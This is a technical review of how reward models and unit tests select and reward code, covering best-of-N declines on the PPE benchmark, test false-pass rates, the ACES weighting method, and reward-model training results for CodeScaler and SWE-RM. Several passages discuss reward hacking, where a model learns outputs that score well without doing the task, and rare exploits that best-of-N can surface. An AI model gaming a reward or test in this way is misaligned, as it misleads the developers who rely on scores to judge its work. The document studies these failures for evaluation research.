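That data came from PPE, a benchmark that Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a reward model to train a language model. The benchmark has 2,555 prompts on five tasks: general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), math (MATH), science questions (GPQA), Python exercises (MBPP Plus) and following instructions (IFEval). For each prompt, one of four models wrote all 32 responses: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-4o mini.

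Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. This makes gains and losses larger than on a full benchmark, where the responses to many prompts are all correct or all incorrect.

Gui and colleagues took the scores of 13 reward models on these responses, which gives 65 combinations of model and task. For each combination they compared the pass rate of the four highest-scored responses out of 32, the top eighth, with the base pass rate. The top eighth did better than average in 59 combinations and worse in six. All six were on MBPP Plus:

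| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Top eighth minus base pass rate | Best N | Pass rate lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 53.7% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 51.4% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 38.7% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 46.4% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 45.2% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 47.7% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |

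The last column is the pass rate at the best N minus the pass rate at N = 32. For Starling-RM-7B, the best N is 1, so choosing the top-scored of 32 programs gave a pass rate 16.5 percentage points lower than taking one at random.

Eurus-RM-7B is the only scorer that clearly helps at first and then does harm as more programs are sampled. Its result peaked at N = 2 and then fell by 5.9 points (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0). The four models with a best N of 1 rank fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so they tend to prefer the wrong program even when there are only two to choose from. That is enough to explain their results without a hidden flaw in how they score the highest-ranked programs.

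The decline isn't typical of reward models. On the other four tasks, none of the 13 had a below-average top-scored eighth. In a separate experiment with 256 answers per problem, four reward models scored solutions to two sets of math problems, and none showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. When one model was given only the answer, formatted as a user's message, its result peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 points at N = 256. It showed no clear decline when a placeholder replaced the question in the usual chat format, so the unusual format may have mattered more than the missing question.

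### Length and the choice of code-writing model

A preference for long answers may explain part of the trouble learned scorers have with code. On MBPP Plus, a baseline from Frick and colleagues that always picks the longer response chose the correct program in only 31% of pairs. Picking the shorter response would have been right about 69% of the time, apart from ties, and only one of the reward models they tested on pairs did better, at 74%. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so problem difficulty can't explain why the shorter one is correct more often, whereas it could explain the difference Zhu and colleagues found between CodeScaler's failing and passing top choices.

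The benchmark's prompt may have made length matter more. Some models had written nearly identical programs, so Frick and colleagues asked for comments explaining each part of the code, to make the responses longer and more varied. A reward model trained to reward thorough explanations could then score a well-explained wrong program higher than a terse correct one.

Gui and colleagues found that the wrong responses that the six reward models placed in the top eighth were about 13% longer than other wrong responses and had about three more lines. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to have text outside the code block and slightly more likely to parse. They were also 13.3 points less likely to contain examples or assertions, so high scores didn't go with every kind of extra material. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't edit the responses to test whether the scores would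 change.

The results also depend on which model wrote the programs. When Eurus-RM-7B scored Llama-3-8B's responses, the pass rate of its top eighth was 13.0 points above average. When it scored Claude 3 Haiku's responses, the pass rate of its top eighth was 12.7 points below average, and the loss between the best N and N = 32 reached 17.8 points. Each of the other five reward models also did better than average with some code-writing models and worse with others. An N that is safe for one combination of scorer and code-writing model may be harmful for another, even on the same benchmark.

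### Capping the number of samples

A developer with some labeled pools can check for a decline and limit N. Gui and colleagues tested this by dividing each task's prompts into two halves:

1. On one half, compare the pass rate of the top eighth with the base pass rate.
2. If the top eighth is worse, find the N between 1 and 32 with the highest pass rate and use it as a cap. Otherwise keep N = 32.
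3. Measure the pass rate on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

The cap raised the pass rate on the six troubled combinations by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with always using N = 32. The average gain over all 65 combinations was 0.85 points, because most needed no cap. After correction for the number of tests, the gains remained clear for Eurus-RM-7B, Starling-RM-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, but not for the other two.

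For three of those four models the best N was 1, so the cap amounts to not using the scorer. This is useful to know, but more as an evaluation of the scorer than as a way to tune N.

Another method worked almost as well. It keeps all 32 candidates and picks one at random, favouring those ranked higher. It uses the labeled half to set how strongly to favour them. This method gained 9.2 points on the six combinations and 0.68 over all 65.

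More surprisingly, the share of pairs ranked correctly predicted where a cap would help about as well as the pass rate of the top eighth did. The two halves of 65 combinations give 130 cases, and a cap clearly helped in nine of them. The pass rate of the top eighth separated these nine from the rest with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.972 for the share of pairs ranked correctly. The difference could easily be chance, with a 95% interval from −0.003 to 0.042.

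On these data, a developer who knows a scorer's within-problem AUC learns little more about whether to worry by examining the top eighth. The top eighth does help in choosing N, because the program selected from a pool of about eight candidates would typically come from it. A developer using either measure would miss the scorer in the worked example, which ranks well overall and whose top eighth still passes 83% of the time. The experiment can't show how common such scorers are, because it has nine positive cases, nearly all on one benchmark.

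### Nemotron on constructed and natural pools

Nemotron's poor result is odd, because it did well on the pools constructed by Ficek and colleagues. On MBPP-R+, it ranked the best of five programs first 75.1% of the time. A correct program ranked first is above all four others, so Nemotron must have ranked the correct program higher in at least 75.1% of correct–incorrect pairs. On the PPE responses, it did so in 47.7% of pairs, although both sets of problems come from MBPP Plus. Frick and colleagues found nearly the same rate, 49%, with their own sample of pairs, but Nemotron scored between 57% and 70% on their other four tasks.

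Both studies used Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, but they may not have used the same output. The model gives each response five separate scores, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Ficek and colleagues used only the correctness score. Frick and colleagues don't specify which score they used, or whether they combined several. A combination that rewards helpfulness or verbosity could easily favour long explanations.

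The documentation for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* defines correctness as "inclusion of all pertinent facts without errors", so the correctness score isn't a direct prediction of test results either. That definition fits an answer to a factual question better than a program that must handle an empty list.

The pools also differ in ways that would make the PPE responses harder to rank:

| | MBPP-R+ | PPE |
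|---|---|---|
| Candidates per problem | 5 | 32 |
| Source of the correct programs | the benchmark's reference solution | the same model as the wrong ones |
| Source of the wrong programs | mostly GPT-4o, often asked to make mistakes | ordinary attempts |
| Spread of quality | even, from failing to passing | whatever the model produced |
| What the scorer reads | the extracted code | the full response, with comments and prose |

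PPE also gave the code-writing models the standard MBPP tests as examples and graded their programs on the remaining, more extensive tests. A model given the standard tests is more likely to get the basic cases right, so more of its failed programs are probably almost correct.

The even spread of quality and the extracted code seem the most likely reasons for Nemotron's success on MBPP-R+, but no experiment has separated their effects from that of the choice of output. Scoring the PPE programs again with the correctness output and without the surrounding text would be a simple test. Until someone does this, the 75.1% result is a poor guide to the model's performance on natural samples, even for the same exercises.

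### No guarantee beyond the size of the pool

A pool of K candidates can show how best-of-N behaves up to N = K, but not reliably beyond that. Suppose a scorer gives its highest scores to a kind of wrong program that makes up 0.1% of samples. A pool of 32 has a 3.2% chance of containing one, so the flaw can lower best-of-32 accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points, which is hard to notice. With 1,000 samples the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%.

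If a flaw affects only the top share t of the ranking, it can change the best-of-N result by at most 1 − (1 − t)^N, which never exceeds Nt. Gui and colleagues use this bound to prove that, for any curve measured up to N = K, another scorer would give almost exactly the same curve up to K and then fall back to the base pass rate. More precise measurements at N ≤ K cannot rule that scorer out. In a mild example from their simulations, which used Student-t errors with 30 degrees of freedom, the result was still rising at N = 512, although it provably must fall eventually. A developer who plans to choose among 256 programs should therefore check the scorer on pools of at least 256.

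One natural safeguard of best-of-N is that it can only return programs the model wrote. This safeguard weakens with each additional sample. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the chance that best-of-N finds a rare exploit, an output that scores well without doing the task, depends on how often the model writes one and how many samples the developer draws.

Di, Ji and colleagues (*Best-of-Majority*, 2026) prove a worst-case version of this. They fix the scorer's average squared error on ordinary samples and ask how bad the top choice can be. Once N is large enough that the pool probably contains a correct answer, the possible shortfall grows with the square root of N until it levels off. A small average error gives no protection at large N, because all of the error may come from rare answers that the scorer greatly overrates.

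Their remedy is to discard answers that are rare among the N samples and then choose the highest-scored of the rest. They prove that this method, unlike best-of-N, doesn't get worse as N grows, and it did better than both best-of-N and majority voting on math problems. It is harder to apply to code because longer programs seldom have identical text, which is also why majority voting did badly on CodeContests. A developer would first have to group programs by what they do, for instance by running them all on the same inputs, as CodeT does. Even then, the method wouldn't discard a mistake that the model makes often.

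## How errors in the unit tests distort the result

Reference tests pass some wrong programs and fail some correct ones, and these mistakes distort every figure used to check a scorer.

### Correcting a pass rate

As before, t and f are the true-pass and false-pass rates, here of the reference tests. If a share c of a scorer's top choices is really correct, then

observed pass rate = tc + f(1 − c).

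Solving for c gives the correction:

true pass rate = (observed pass rate − f) / (t − f).

Tests that accept wrong programs make the top-1 error look smaller than it is. If the top choices pass on 80% of problems, the measured error is 20%. But if the tests accept every correct program and also 30% of wrong ones, the top choices are correct on only (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 71%, of problems, and the real error is 29%. Rejecting correct programs has the opposite effect. If the same tests accepted only 86% of correct programs, the top choices would be correct on (0.8 − 0.3)/(0.86 − 0.3), or 89%, of problems, and the real error would be 11%.

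The corrected figure is also less precise, because the formula divides the sampling error by t − f. With t = 1 and f = 0.3, the 95% interval for an 80% pass rate on 164 problems widens from about ±6 points to about ±9, even if the researcher knows t and f exactly.

Test errors shrink the observed best-worst gap. The same equation applies to the top and bottom choices, so the constant f cancels when we subtract, and the observed gap is (t − f) times the true one. In this example, t − f is 0.70, so a true gap of 0.50 becomes 0.35.

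The within-problem AUC also moves toward 0.5. If half the candidates are correct, these tests pass 65% of all candidates, and 77% of those that pass are correct. A scorer with a true AUC of 0.80 then gets a measured AUC of 0.77 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.50, or 0.73, because both programs are wrong in the other 23% of comparisons. The same lenient tests can therefore understate a scorer's top-1 error while making its ranking look worse than it is.

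### How often tests are wrong

HumanEval Plus is a stricter version of HumanEval from EvalPlus, a 2023 project by Jiawei Liu and colleagues. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4's pass rate with one sample fell from 81.5% on HumanEval to 70.5% on HumanEval Plus, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 68.4% to 58.8%. If the larger test suite classifies every program correctly, 37% of GPT-4's wrong programs and 23% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's passed the original tests. This fits Iyengar's finding that stronger models' mistakes pass short tests more often.

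*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) introduced CodeContests along with AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. The site Codeforces doesn't show long test cases in full, so the researchers created extra tests by altering existing inputs. Together with filtering, these tests cut the estimated false positive rate from 62% to 4%.

These rates are probably shares of accepted programs that are wrong. The paper notes that drawing fewer samples tends to lower them, which would not happen if they were shares of wrong programs that were accepted. The 4% also seems to exclude programs that are correct but too slow.

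He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, measured both kinds of test error against official verdicts. They had three language models write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, another contest site. They submitted the Codeforces programs to the site's own judge and ran the AtCoder programs on official tests. They also took human submissions to 800 Codeforces problems, which came with verdicts. They then ran all these programs on CodeContests-style tests and on their own suite, HardTests. The table averages the results over four levels of difficulty:

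| Programs written by | Tests | Accepted programs that are correct | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | CodeContests | 51.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HardTests | 79.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o | CodeContests | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o | HardTests | 93.2% | 96.5% |
| People | CodeContests | 77.9% | 86.3% |
| People | HardTests | 79.1% | 93.0% |

The third column is the tests' precision. Precision also depends on the base pass rate, so comparing the two suites on it is fair only when both are run on the same programs. On the hardest problems, the CodeContests tests accepted 8.3 of the 7B model's wrong programs for every correct one, and HardTests accepted 0.8. The model probably solved few of these problems, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

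Many of the mistakes that tests miss concern speed. Of the wrong programs written by language models, 30.0% failed by exceeding the time limit, compared with 14.9% of those written by people. He, Choi and colleagues give the example of summing the distances from every point in a tree to its root. A program that walks each path separately is fast on random trees, whose branches are short, but far too slow on a tree that is one long chain, so a test suite must include a large chain to catch it.

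HardTests has a language model write programs that generate test inputs, some designed to break common wrong approaches. When the tests used only inputs that the language model wrote directly, 42.4% of the programs they accepted from a 7B model were correct, compared with 79.2% for the full suite.

Unit tests that compare a program's output with a single stored answer can reject correct programs when a problem has several valid answers. For this reason, 25.4% of the problems in HardTests need a special checking function.

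A poorly written checker can distort results more than a short list of tests. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed several checkers by feeding them many automatically generated cases to find mistakes. The code checker, which was deliberately flawed, ran only the visible tests and accepted programs that merely printed the expected text. On simple tasks such as reversing a string, it accepted 55.7% of the wrong programs.

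Ray then repaired the checker step by step. Requiring the function to return its answer cut the false-pass rate from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero. Ray designed the flaws, the wrong programs and the repairs, so these numbers illustrate how checkers fail but don't estimate the error rate of real benchmarks.

### One test or ten

Orlanski and colleagues drew random subsets of the CodeContests tests to check whether their filters depended on a lucky choice. For programs written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they report an average false positive rate of 86.3% with one test and 60.1% with ten. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the rates were 79.6% and 51.2%.

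These figures make sense as the share of accepted programs that are wrong. They can't be the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. The 1.5B model's average program passes only 6% of its tests, so a random test can't accept 86.3% of the wrong programs.

On that reading, one test accepts about 6.3 wrong programs for every correct one, and ten tests accept about 1.5. The nine extra tests therefore remove roughly three quarters of the wrong programs that passed the first. That is modest for nine tests, since a single test rejects more than nine in ten of all the model's programs. The wrong programs that pass the first test must be much harder to catch than the average wrong program.

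For a given problem, the rates varied by only 3 to 5 points between random test subsets of the same size. Orlanski and colleagues conclude that wrong programs tend to fail many tests, so any one test is about as useful as another. This is true of most wrong programs, but those that a good scorer mistakenly ranks highly are more likely to pass the tests.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the tests accept a scorer's wrong top choices as often as they accept other wrong programs. This is doubtful for a scorer trained on similar tests, because it may have learned to prefer programs with bugs that the tests miss. Its wrong top choices would then pass more often than other wrong programs.

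In the earlier example, 80% of the top choices passed the tests, and the tests accepted 30% of wrong programs overall, so the correction gave 71% of the top choices as correct. But if the tests accept 50% of the wrong top choices, only 60% of the top choices are correct, and if they accept 70%, only 33% are correct.

Sun and colleagues' results show that even an untrained scorer can have this problem. They took about 200 GPT-3.5-Turbo programs per problem and chose the one that passed the most generated tests. Of the chosen programs, 80.5% passed HumanEval's original tests. The correction, using the 23% false-pass rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo's programs in general, gives an estimate of 75% correct, but only 69.5% passed HumanEval Plus.

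The original tests accepted 36% of the wrong top choices, probably because the generated and original tests both use mostly ordinary inputs, so a program that fails only on unusual inputs does well on both. The mix of problems may also contribute, because selection more readily removes wrong programs on problems where they are easy to catch.

In Ray's experiments, selection raised the false-pass rate. At first, 53% of the programs in one test set were wrong but passed a flawed code checker. Ray kept those programs and altered them further, and after one round every program in the set was a false pass. Ray notes that such mistakes are "not uniform random label errors", since each flaw lets through a recognizable family of wrong programs.

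The best remedy is to measure the false-pass rate on the scorer's top choices, either by running a stricter test suite on them or by submitting them to an official judge. Each problem has only one top choice, so this takes much less work than rechecking every candidate.

### Two accepted programs that disagree

*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* describes a wrong program that passed a full test suite. The problem starts with a list of numbers. Each move removes two neighbouring numbers and scores the difference between them, until at most one number is left. A correct program must find the highest possible total.

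Two programs passed the tests, but they gave different answers for the list [98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96]. The first returned 159, which these moves achieve:

1. Remove 98 and 77, for 21 points.
2. Remove 86 and 25, for 61 points.
3. Remove 2 and 79, which are now neighbours, for 77 points.

The second program returned 167, which is impossible. Tracing its code shows that it paired 98 with 2 for 96 points and 25 with 96 for 71 points. No move can remove 77 alone from between 98 and 2, so those two can never become neighbours. Likewise, 79 separates 25 and 96.

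If a scorer ranked the second program first, the benchmark would count that as a success. The scorer would get no credit for ranking the first program above the second, because both have the same label.

The researchers found the list with a language model they had trained to find inputs on which two programs disagree. The model can run code while it searches. In the final stage of training, it received a reward of 1 for a valid input that made the programs' outputs differ, 0 for a valid input that didn't, and −1 for an invalid input. It can search without needing the correct output, because if a problem allows only one correct output for each input, any disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong.

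Such inputs can also help choose a program. The researchers ran 64 candidates per problem on each input and gave a vote to every candidate in the largest group with matching outputs. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a random choice was correct 62.8% of the time. Voting with randomly generated inputs raised this to 70.2%, and voting with the trained model's inputs raised it to 74.5%. Wrong expected outputs can't affect this method because it doesn't use any, but like CodeT, it can fail when many wrong programs produce the same outputs.

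### Weighting tests by their agreement

Sun and colleagues found that wrong programs passed some generated tests more often than correct programs did. This was true of 18.8% of the generated tests with expected outputs on HumanEval and 26.3% on MBPP. These shares exclude tests that gave every program the same result, and problems whose candidates were all correct or all wrong.

Their method, ACES, gives less weight to tests that disagree with the others:

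1. Set one test aside and rank the programs by how many of the other tests they pass.
2. Calculate the AUC for the set-aside test, which is the chance that a program passing it ranks above a program failing it.
3. Give the test a weight of (AUC − 0.5) × p(1 − p), where p is the share of programs that pass it. If the AUC is below 0.5, the weight is zero.
4. Repeat this for every test, then score each program by the total weight of the tests it passes.

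In a small example with five programs and four tests, the AUCs are 1.00 for test A, 0.75 for B, 0.67 for C and 0.17 for D, which give weights of 0.12, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.

| Program | Tests it passes | Number passed | ACES score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 3 | 0.20 |
| 2 | A, B, C | 3 | 0.20 |
| 3 | A, B, D | 3 | 0.16 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0.04 |
| 5 | D | 1 | 0 |

Counting passed tests leaves the first three programs tied. ACES ranks programs 1 and 2 above program 3, because the programs that pass test D do badly on the other tests.

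The weights follow from a result that Sun and colleagues prove. On average,

AUC − ½ = π(1 − π) / (p(1 − p)) × (A − ½) × (α − β).

π is the share of candidates that are correct, and A is the chance that the other tests rank a correct candidate above a wrong one. α and β are the shares of correct and wrong candidates, respectively, that pass the set-aside test. Multiplying by p(1 − p) leaves a weight roughly proportional to α − β, which measures how well the test separates correct candidates from wrong ones. The same identity describes how faulty reference tests lower a scorer's AUC. With the earlier numbers, the AUC again falls from 0.80 to 0.73.

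The method needs A to be above ½. If tests that favour wrong programs carry most of the weight, the good tests appear to disagree with the rest. The proof also assumes that among correct programs, and likewise among wrong ones, passing one test is independent of passing another. This assumption fails when wrong programs share a mistake.

A second version, ACES-O, starts from equal weights and adjusts them in small steps to increase the agreement. The table shows how often the chosen program was correct, using GPT-3.5-Turbo's programs and about 500 generated tests per problem:

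| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval Plus | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random program | 68.38% | 58.75% | 66.80% |
| CodeT | 78.05% | 67.87% | 71.90% |
| Most tests passed | 80.49% | 69.51% | 68.62% |
| ACES, fixed formula | 82.93% | 71.34% | 71.19% |
| ACES-O | 84.15% | 74.39% | 72.37% |

ACES-O did best on all three benchmarks, but on HumanEval it beat simple counting by only six problems out of 164. The researchers also used different settings for different benchmarks, which may have helped it. The fixed formula, which has no settings to adjust, beat counting by four problems on HumanEval and three on HumanEval Plus, but was slightly behind CodeT on MBPP.

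The fixed formula and ACES-O both struggled where the tests were poor. On 52 MBPP problems, the average test favoured wrong programs or did not distinguish them from correct ones. The fixed formula chose a correct program on 9 of these problems, and ACES-O did so on 16.

### A false statement in the prompt

Agreement between tests is weak evidence that a program is correct when the tests all come from the same misunderstanding. Suppose a task asks for the largest number in a list, but the prompt wrongly says that the list is always sorted from smallest to largest. A model may write a program that returns the last number. If the model also writes the tests from this prompt, it may use only sorted lists, and the program will pass every test even though it returns 4 instead of 9 for [3, 9, 4].

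*Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of adding one false sentence to programming tasks while leaving the hidden reference tests unchanged. From 64 programs per problem, the researchers chose the one that passed the largest share of generated tests. The false sentence lowered the chosen program's pass rate in all 11 combinations of model and benchmark they tried, by 8.43 percentage points overall.

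About half of that drop came from problems that no longer had a correct candidate. The rest came from selection errors, where a correct program was available but the tests led to a wrong one. These errors rose by 4.31 points. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval Plus, coverage fell from 90.5% to 84.0%, while selection error rose from 5.2% to 14.3%.

The tests had changed along with the programs. With the original prompt, 40.6% of the input lists in the 32B model's tests for HumanEval Plus were unsorted. Adding a false statement that the lists were sorted reduced the share to 21.8%. When a true but irrelevant sentence was added instead, the share was 41.8%.

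To separate the effect of the tests from that of the programs, He, Wang and colleagues kept the same programs, written from the false prompts, and removed the false sentence only for the model writing the tests. Avoidable wrong choices fell by 2.9 to 7.9 points with all three test-writing models. The misleading tests therefore contributed to the wrong choices, as did the misleading programs.

Writing more tests from the same prompt barely helped. With the 7B model, going from five tests to 30 left the rate of avoidable wrong choices unchanged on HumanEval Plus and lowered it by 2.6 points on MBPP.

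The experiments don't show how common such false statements are in practice. The prompt allows a program to rely on sorted lists, so whether that program counts as wrong depends on which description the user meant. The closest everyday case may be out-of-date documentation, where the code must handle inputs that the documentation rules out.

The pattern of test results helped predict avoidable wrong choices. A simple predictor using 13 features, including how widely the candidates' scores varied and how many candidates had identical results, identified these choices with an AUC of 0.846 without access to the hidden tests. Three features describing the generated tests themselves, including the share that contradicted the false statement, reached only 0.539 on their own.

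Changing the source of evidence helped more than adding tests. With the 7B model on HumanEval Plus, the chosen program was correct 77.0% of the time under the false prompt, and adding tests raised this to 78.0%. The strongest alternative used a separate auditor to assess each program's robustness without relying on the prompt's false statement. It reached 82.4%, about the same as the 82.1% with the original prompt. The gain amounts to only about eight problems.

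## Whether a good ranker also works as a training reward

A scorer that picks good programs might also help train the model that writes them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several programs for a problem, each program receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded programs more likely. The reward for code usually comes from running unit tests. A learned scorer could provide the reward for problems without tests, but some scorers that select programs well are poor training rewards.

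### How training uses the scores

Best-of-N depends only on which program comes first, whereas training uses every score. Zhu and colleagues and Shum and colleagues both use training methods that compare each program with the others written for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes a program with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two scorers rate the same four programs:

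| Program | Correct? | Scorer 1 | Advantage | Scorer 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.13 |
| B | yes | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.2 | −0.85 |
| C | no | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.8 | +0.85 |
| D | no | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.1 | −1.13 |

Both scorers put A first and D last, so their best-of-4 results and best-worst gaps are identical. But when used as a reward, scorer 2 trains the model to write more programs like C, which is wrong, and fewer like B, which is correct.

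When all the programs for a problem fail, the scores can't change the result of selection, but they can still affect training. If the reward comes from test results, every program gets the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A learned scorer still gives the programs different scores, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences into large advantages. This helps if programs that are closer to correct get higher scores, but if longer programs do, the model learns to write longer programs.

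Training also changes the programs that the scorer has to judge. If the scorer overrates some kind of wrong program, the model writes more programs of that kind. Earlier tests of the scorer on the original model's programs may have included very few of them.

### Three measures, three orders

Zhu and colleagues compared five reward models on three measures. For the first, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each reward model on DeepCoder's 24,000 problems, then measured the average pass rate of its programs on four benchmarks. The second is the best-of-8 pass rate on four benchmarks, apparently with programs from the CURE-trained model. The third is RM-Bench, which tests whether a scorer prefers the better of two responses. Code makes up only a quarter of the RM-Bench average, and the rest is chat, math and safety.

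| Reward model | After training | Best-of-8 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8B | 29.33 | 41.17 | 81.46 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 33.19 | 40.48 | 72.20 |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 35.40 | 38.16 | 78.83 |
| CodeScaler-4B | 37.20 | 39.82 | 82.86 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 38.56 | 44.15 | 84.05 |

The model scored 24.96 before training and 37.01 after training with real tests as the reward.

Skywork, AceCodeRM and CodeScaler-1.7B rank in opposite orders on training results and on best-of-8. Across all ten pairs of reward models, these two measures agree on which model is better for five pairs and disagree for the other five, which is what chance would produce. RM-Bench agrees with the training results on eight of the ten pairs, even though most of it is unrelated to code.

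Five reward models are too few to settle how closely the measures are related. The four weaker models' best-of-8 results span only three points, and the paper gives no error bars for them. The CodeScaler models also had an advantage as training rewards, because they had learned from programs that Qwen3-8B-Base itself wrote for the DeepCoder problems.

That advantage doesn't explain all of CodeScaler's success. The 8B version also beat real tests as a reward on two sets of machine-written problems it wasn't trained on, by 1.72 points on KodCode and 0.64 on rStarCoder. However, the tests in these sets are less reliable than DeepCoder's, so they were easier to beat.

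### Broken programs and a collapse

The comparison with Skywork was slightly uneven because CodeScaler's training included two safeguards that Skywork's did not. Code with broken syntax always fails tests, but a reward model may give it a high score. Zhu and colleagues checked that each response contained a single block of code that Python could parse, and gave a reward of 0 if it did not. They also converted every other score z to ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive, so a broken program could never receive a higher reward than a valid one. For example, a score of 6 stays at about 6, and a score of −6 becomes about 0.002.

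Early in training, the share of responses with invalid code rose to at least 30%. By step 250, it had fallen to about 7% for the 8B model and 1.3% for a 14B model.

With Skywork as the training reward, adding both safeguards raised the average from 29.33 to 32.00, which closed about a third of the gap with training on real tests. Replacing Skywork with CodeScaler then added another 6.6 points. Even with the safeguards, Skywork gave a lower average than AceCodeRM, although Skywork was better at selection. If AceCodeRM was also used without the safeguards, and they would have helped it as much, its average would have been about 35.9, slightly above CodeScaler-1.7B's.

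The researchers then added 20,000 problems written by GPT-4o, with no tests, for a total of 44,000. When they trained with Skywork, the model's responses became extremely long and their scores dropped rapidly. The best version saved before this collapse averaged 30.98. Training with AceCodeRM didn't collapse, but the model kept getting worse. It averaged 32.43, compared with 39.60 for CodeScaler.

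In reward hacking, a model learns to produce outputs that score well without doing the task, so scores rise while quality falls. With Skywork as the reward, the scores fell too, which looks more like unstable training than reward hacking. Zhu and colleagues tested whether CodeScaler led to reward hacking by extending the 24,000-problem run from 250 steps to 650. The scores and the pass rate kept rising together.

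### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

A scorer that ranks every pair correctly is always the best choice for best-of-N, but it can still be a poor training reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that learning is slow when the scorer gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the model is likely to write. The minimum time needed for a given improvement scales as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of those scores. Dividing V by 1,000 therefore raises this minimum tenfold.

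The experiments used general instructions rather than code, with a strong reward model standing in for true quality. Compressing that model's scores without changing their order gave a perfectly accurate scorer with low variance. Five ordinary reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of the trained model's own outputs correctly, but their scores had higher variance, and training with them improved true quality faster than training with the compressed scores. After one pass through the data, improvement in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own outputs, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of scorers, one of which was built to separate accuracy from variance. Accuracy mattered more over longer training, when true quality leveled off sooner with the less accurate scorers and sometimes fell.

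The result applies less directly to CodeScaler, which divides by each group's standard deviation. This cancels the overall scale of the scores, so shrinking them all a hundredfold would leave the advantages unchanged. The relative spacing of the scores within a group still matters.

### Equal selection, unequal training

Shum and colleagues found a similar mismatch while developing SWE-RM, their scorer for repairs to software projects. Two early versions, A and B, were almost equally good at selection, raising the share of tasks solved by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training with A as the reward improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed. A's AUC was 0.095 higher, and its calibration error was about a third of B's.

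A scorer that gives probabilities is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 succeed. To measure *calibration error*, researchers sort attempts into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share that succeeded:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of attempts in the bin) × |average score − share correct|.

Shum and colleagues use ten bins, but this example uses two. Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to 20 attempts, of which 12 are correct, and 0.3 to another 20, of which 4 are correct. The fractions correct are 0.6 and 0.2, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. Replacing 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.3 with 0.2 would reduce the error to zero without changing the ranking.

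Calibration can therefore vary a lot while selection hardly changes. When Shum and colleagues trained scorers on two successful attempts for every failure, the calibration error was 0.080, and the attempts chosen from sets of 32 solved 62.0% of tasks. With one success for every eight failures, the error rose to 0.349, but the chosen attempts still solved 60.2%.

They then trained a coding agent with four different rewards and tested it on four other sets of tasks:

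| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated scorer | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

On SWE-bench Verified, a model trained on a reward combining SWE-RM's score with test results reached 54.8%, while one trained on test results alone reached 51.8%. The combined reward is SWE-RM's score, plus 1 if the attempt passes the tests or minus 0.5 if it doesn't finish. If the attempt finishes but fails, the reward is the score alone. Because the score lies between 0 and 1, it can separate attempts with the same test result but can't put a failing attempt above a passing one.

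### Was calibration the cause?

Shum and colleagues argue that a reward needs good calibration as well as a high AUC, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of either. Version A learned from attempts by several models on several collections of tasks. Version B learned only from Claude's attempts on one collection, with four failures for every success. The poorly calibrated scorer in the table had 5,000 training examples, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM. Any of these differences could have affected training.

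Calibrated scores don't always lead, on average, to the same update as true correctness labels, although the researchers also give a mathematical argument that they do. For example, if 40% of all attempts succeed, a scorer that gives every attempt 0.4 has zero calibration error, but every advantage is also zero, so the model learns nothing.

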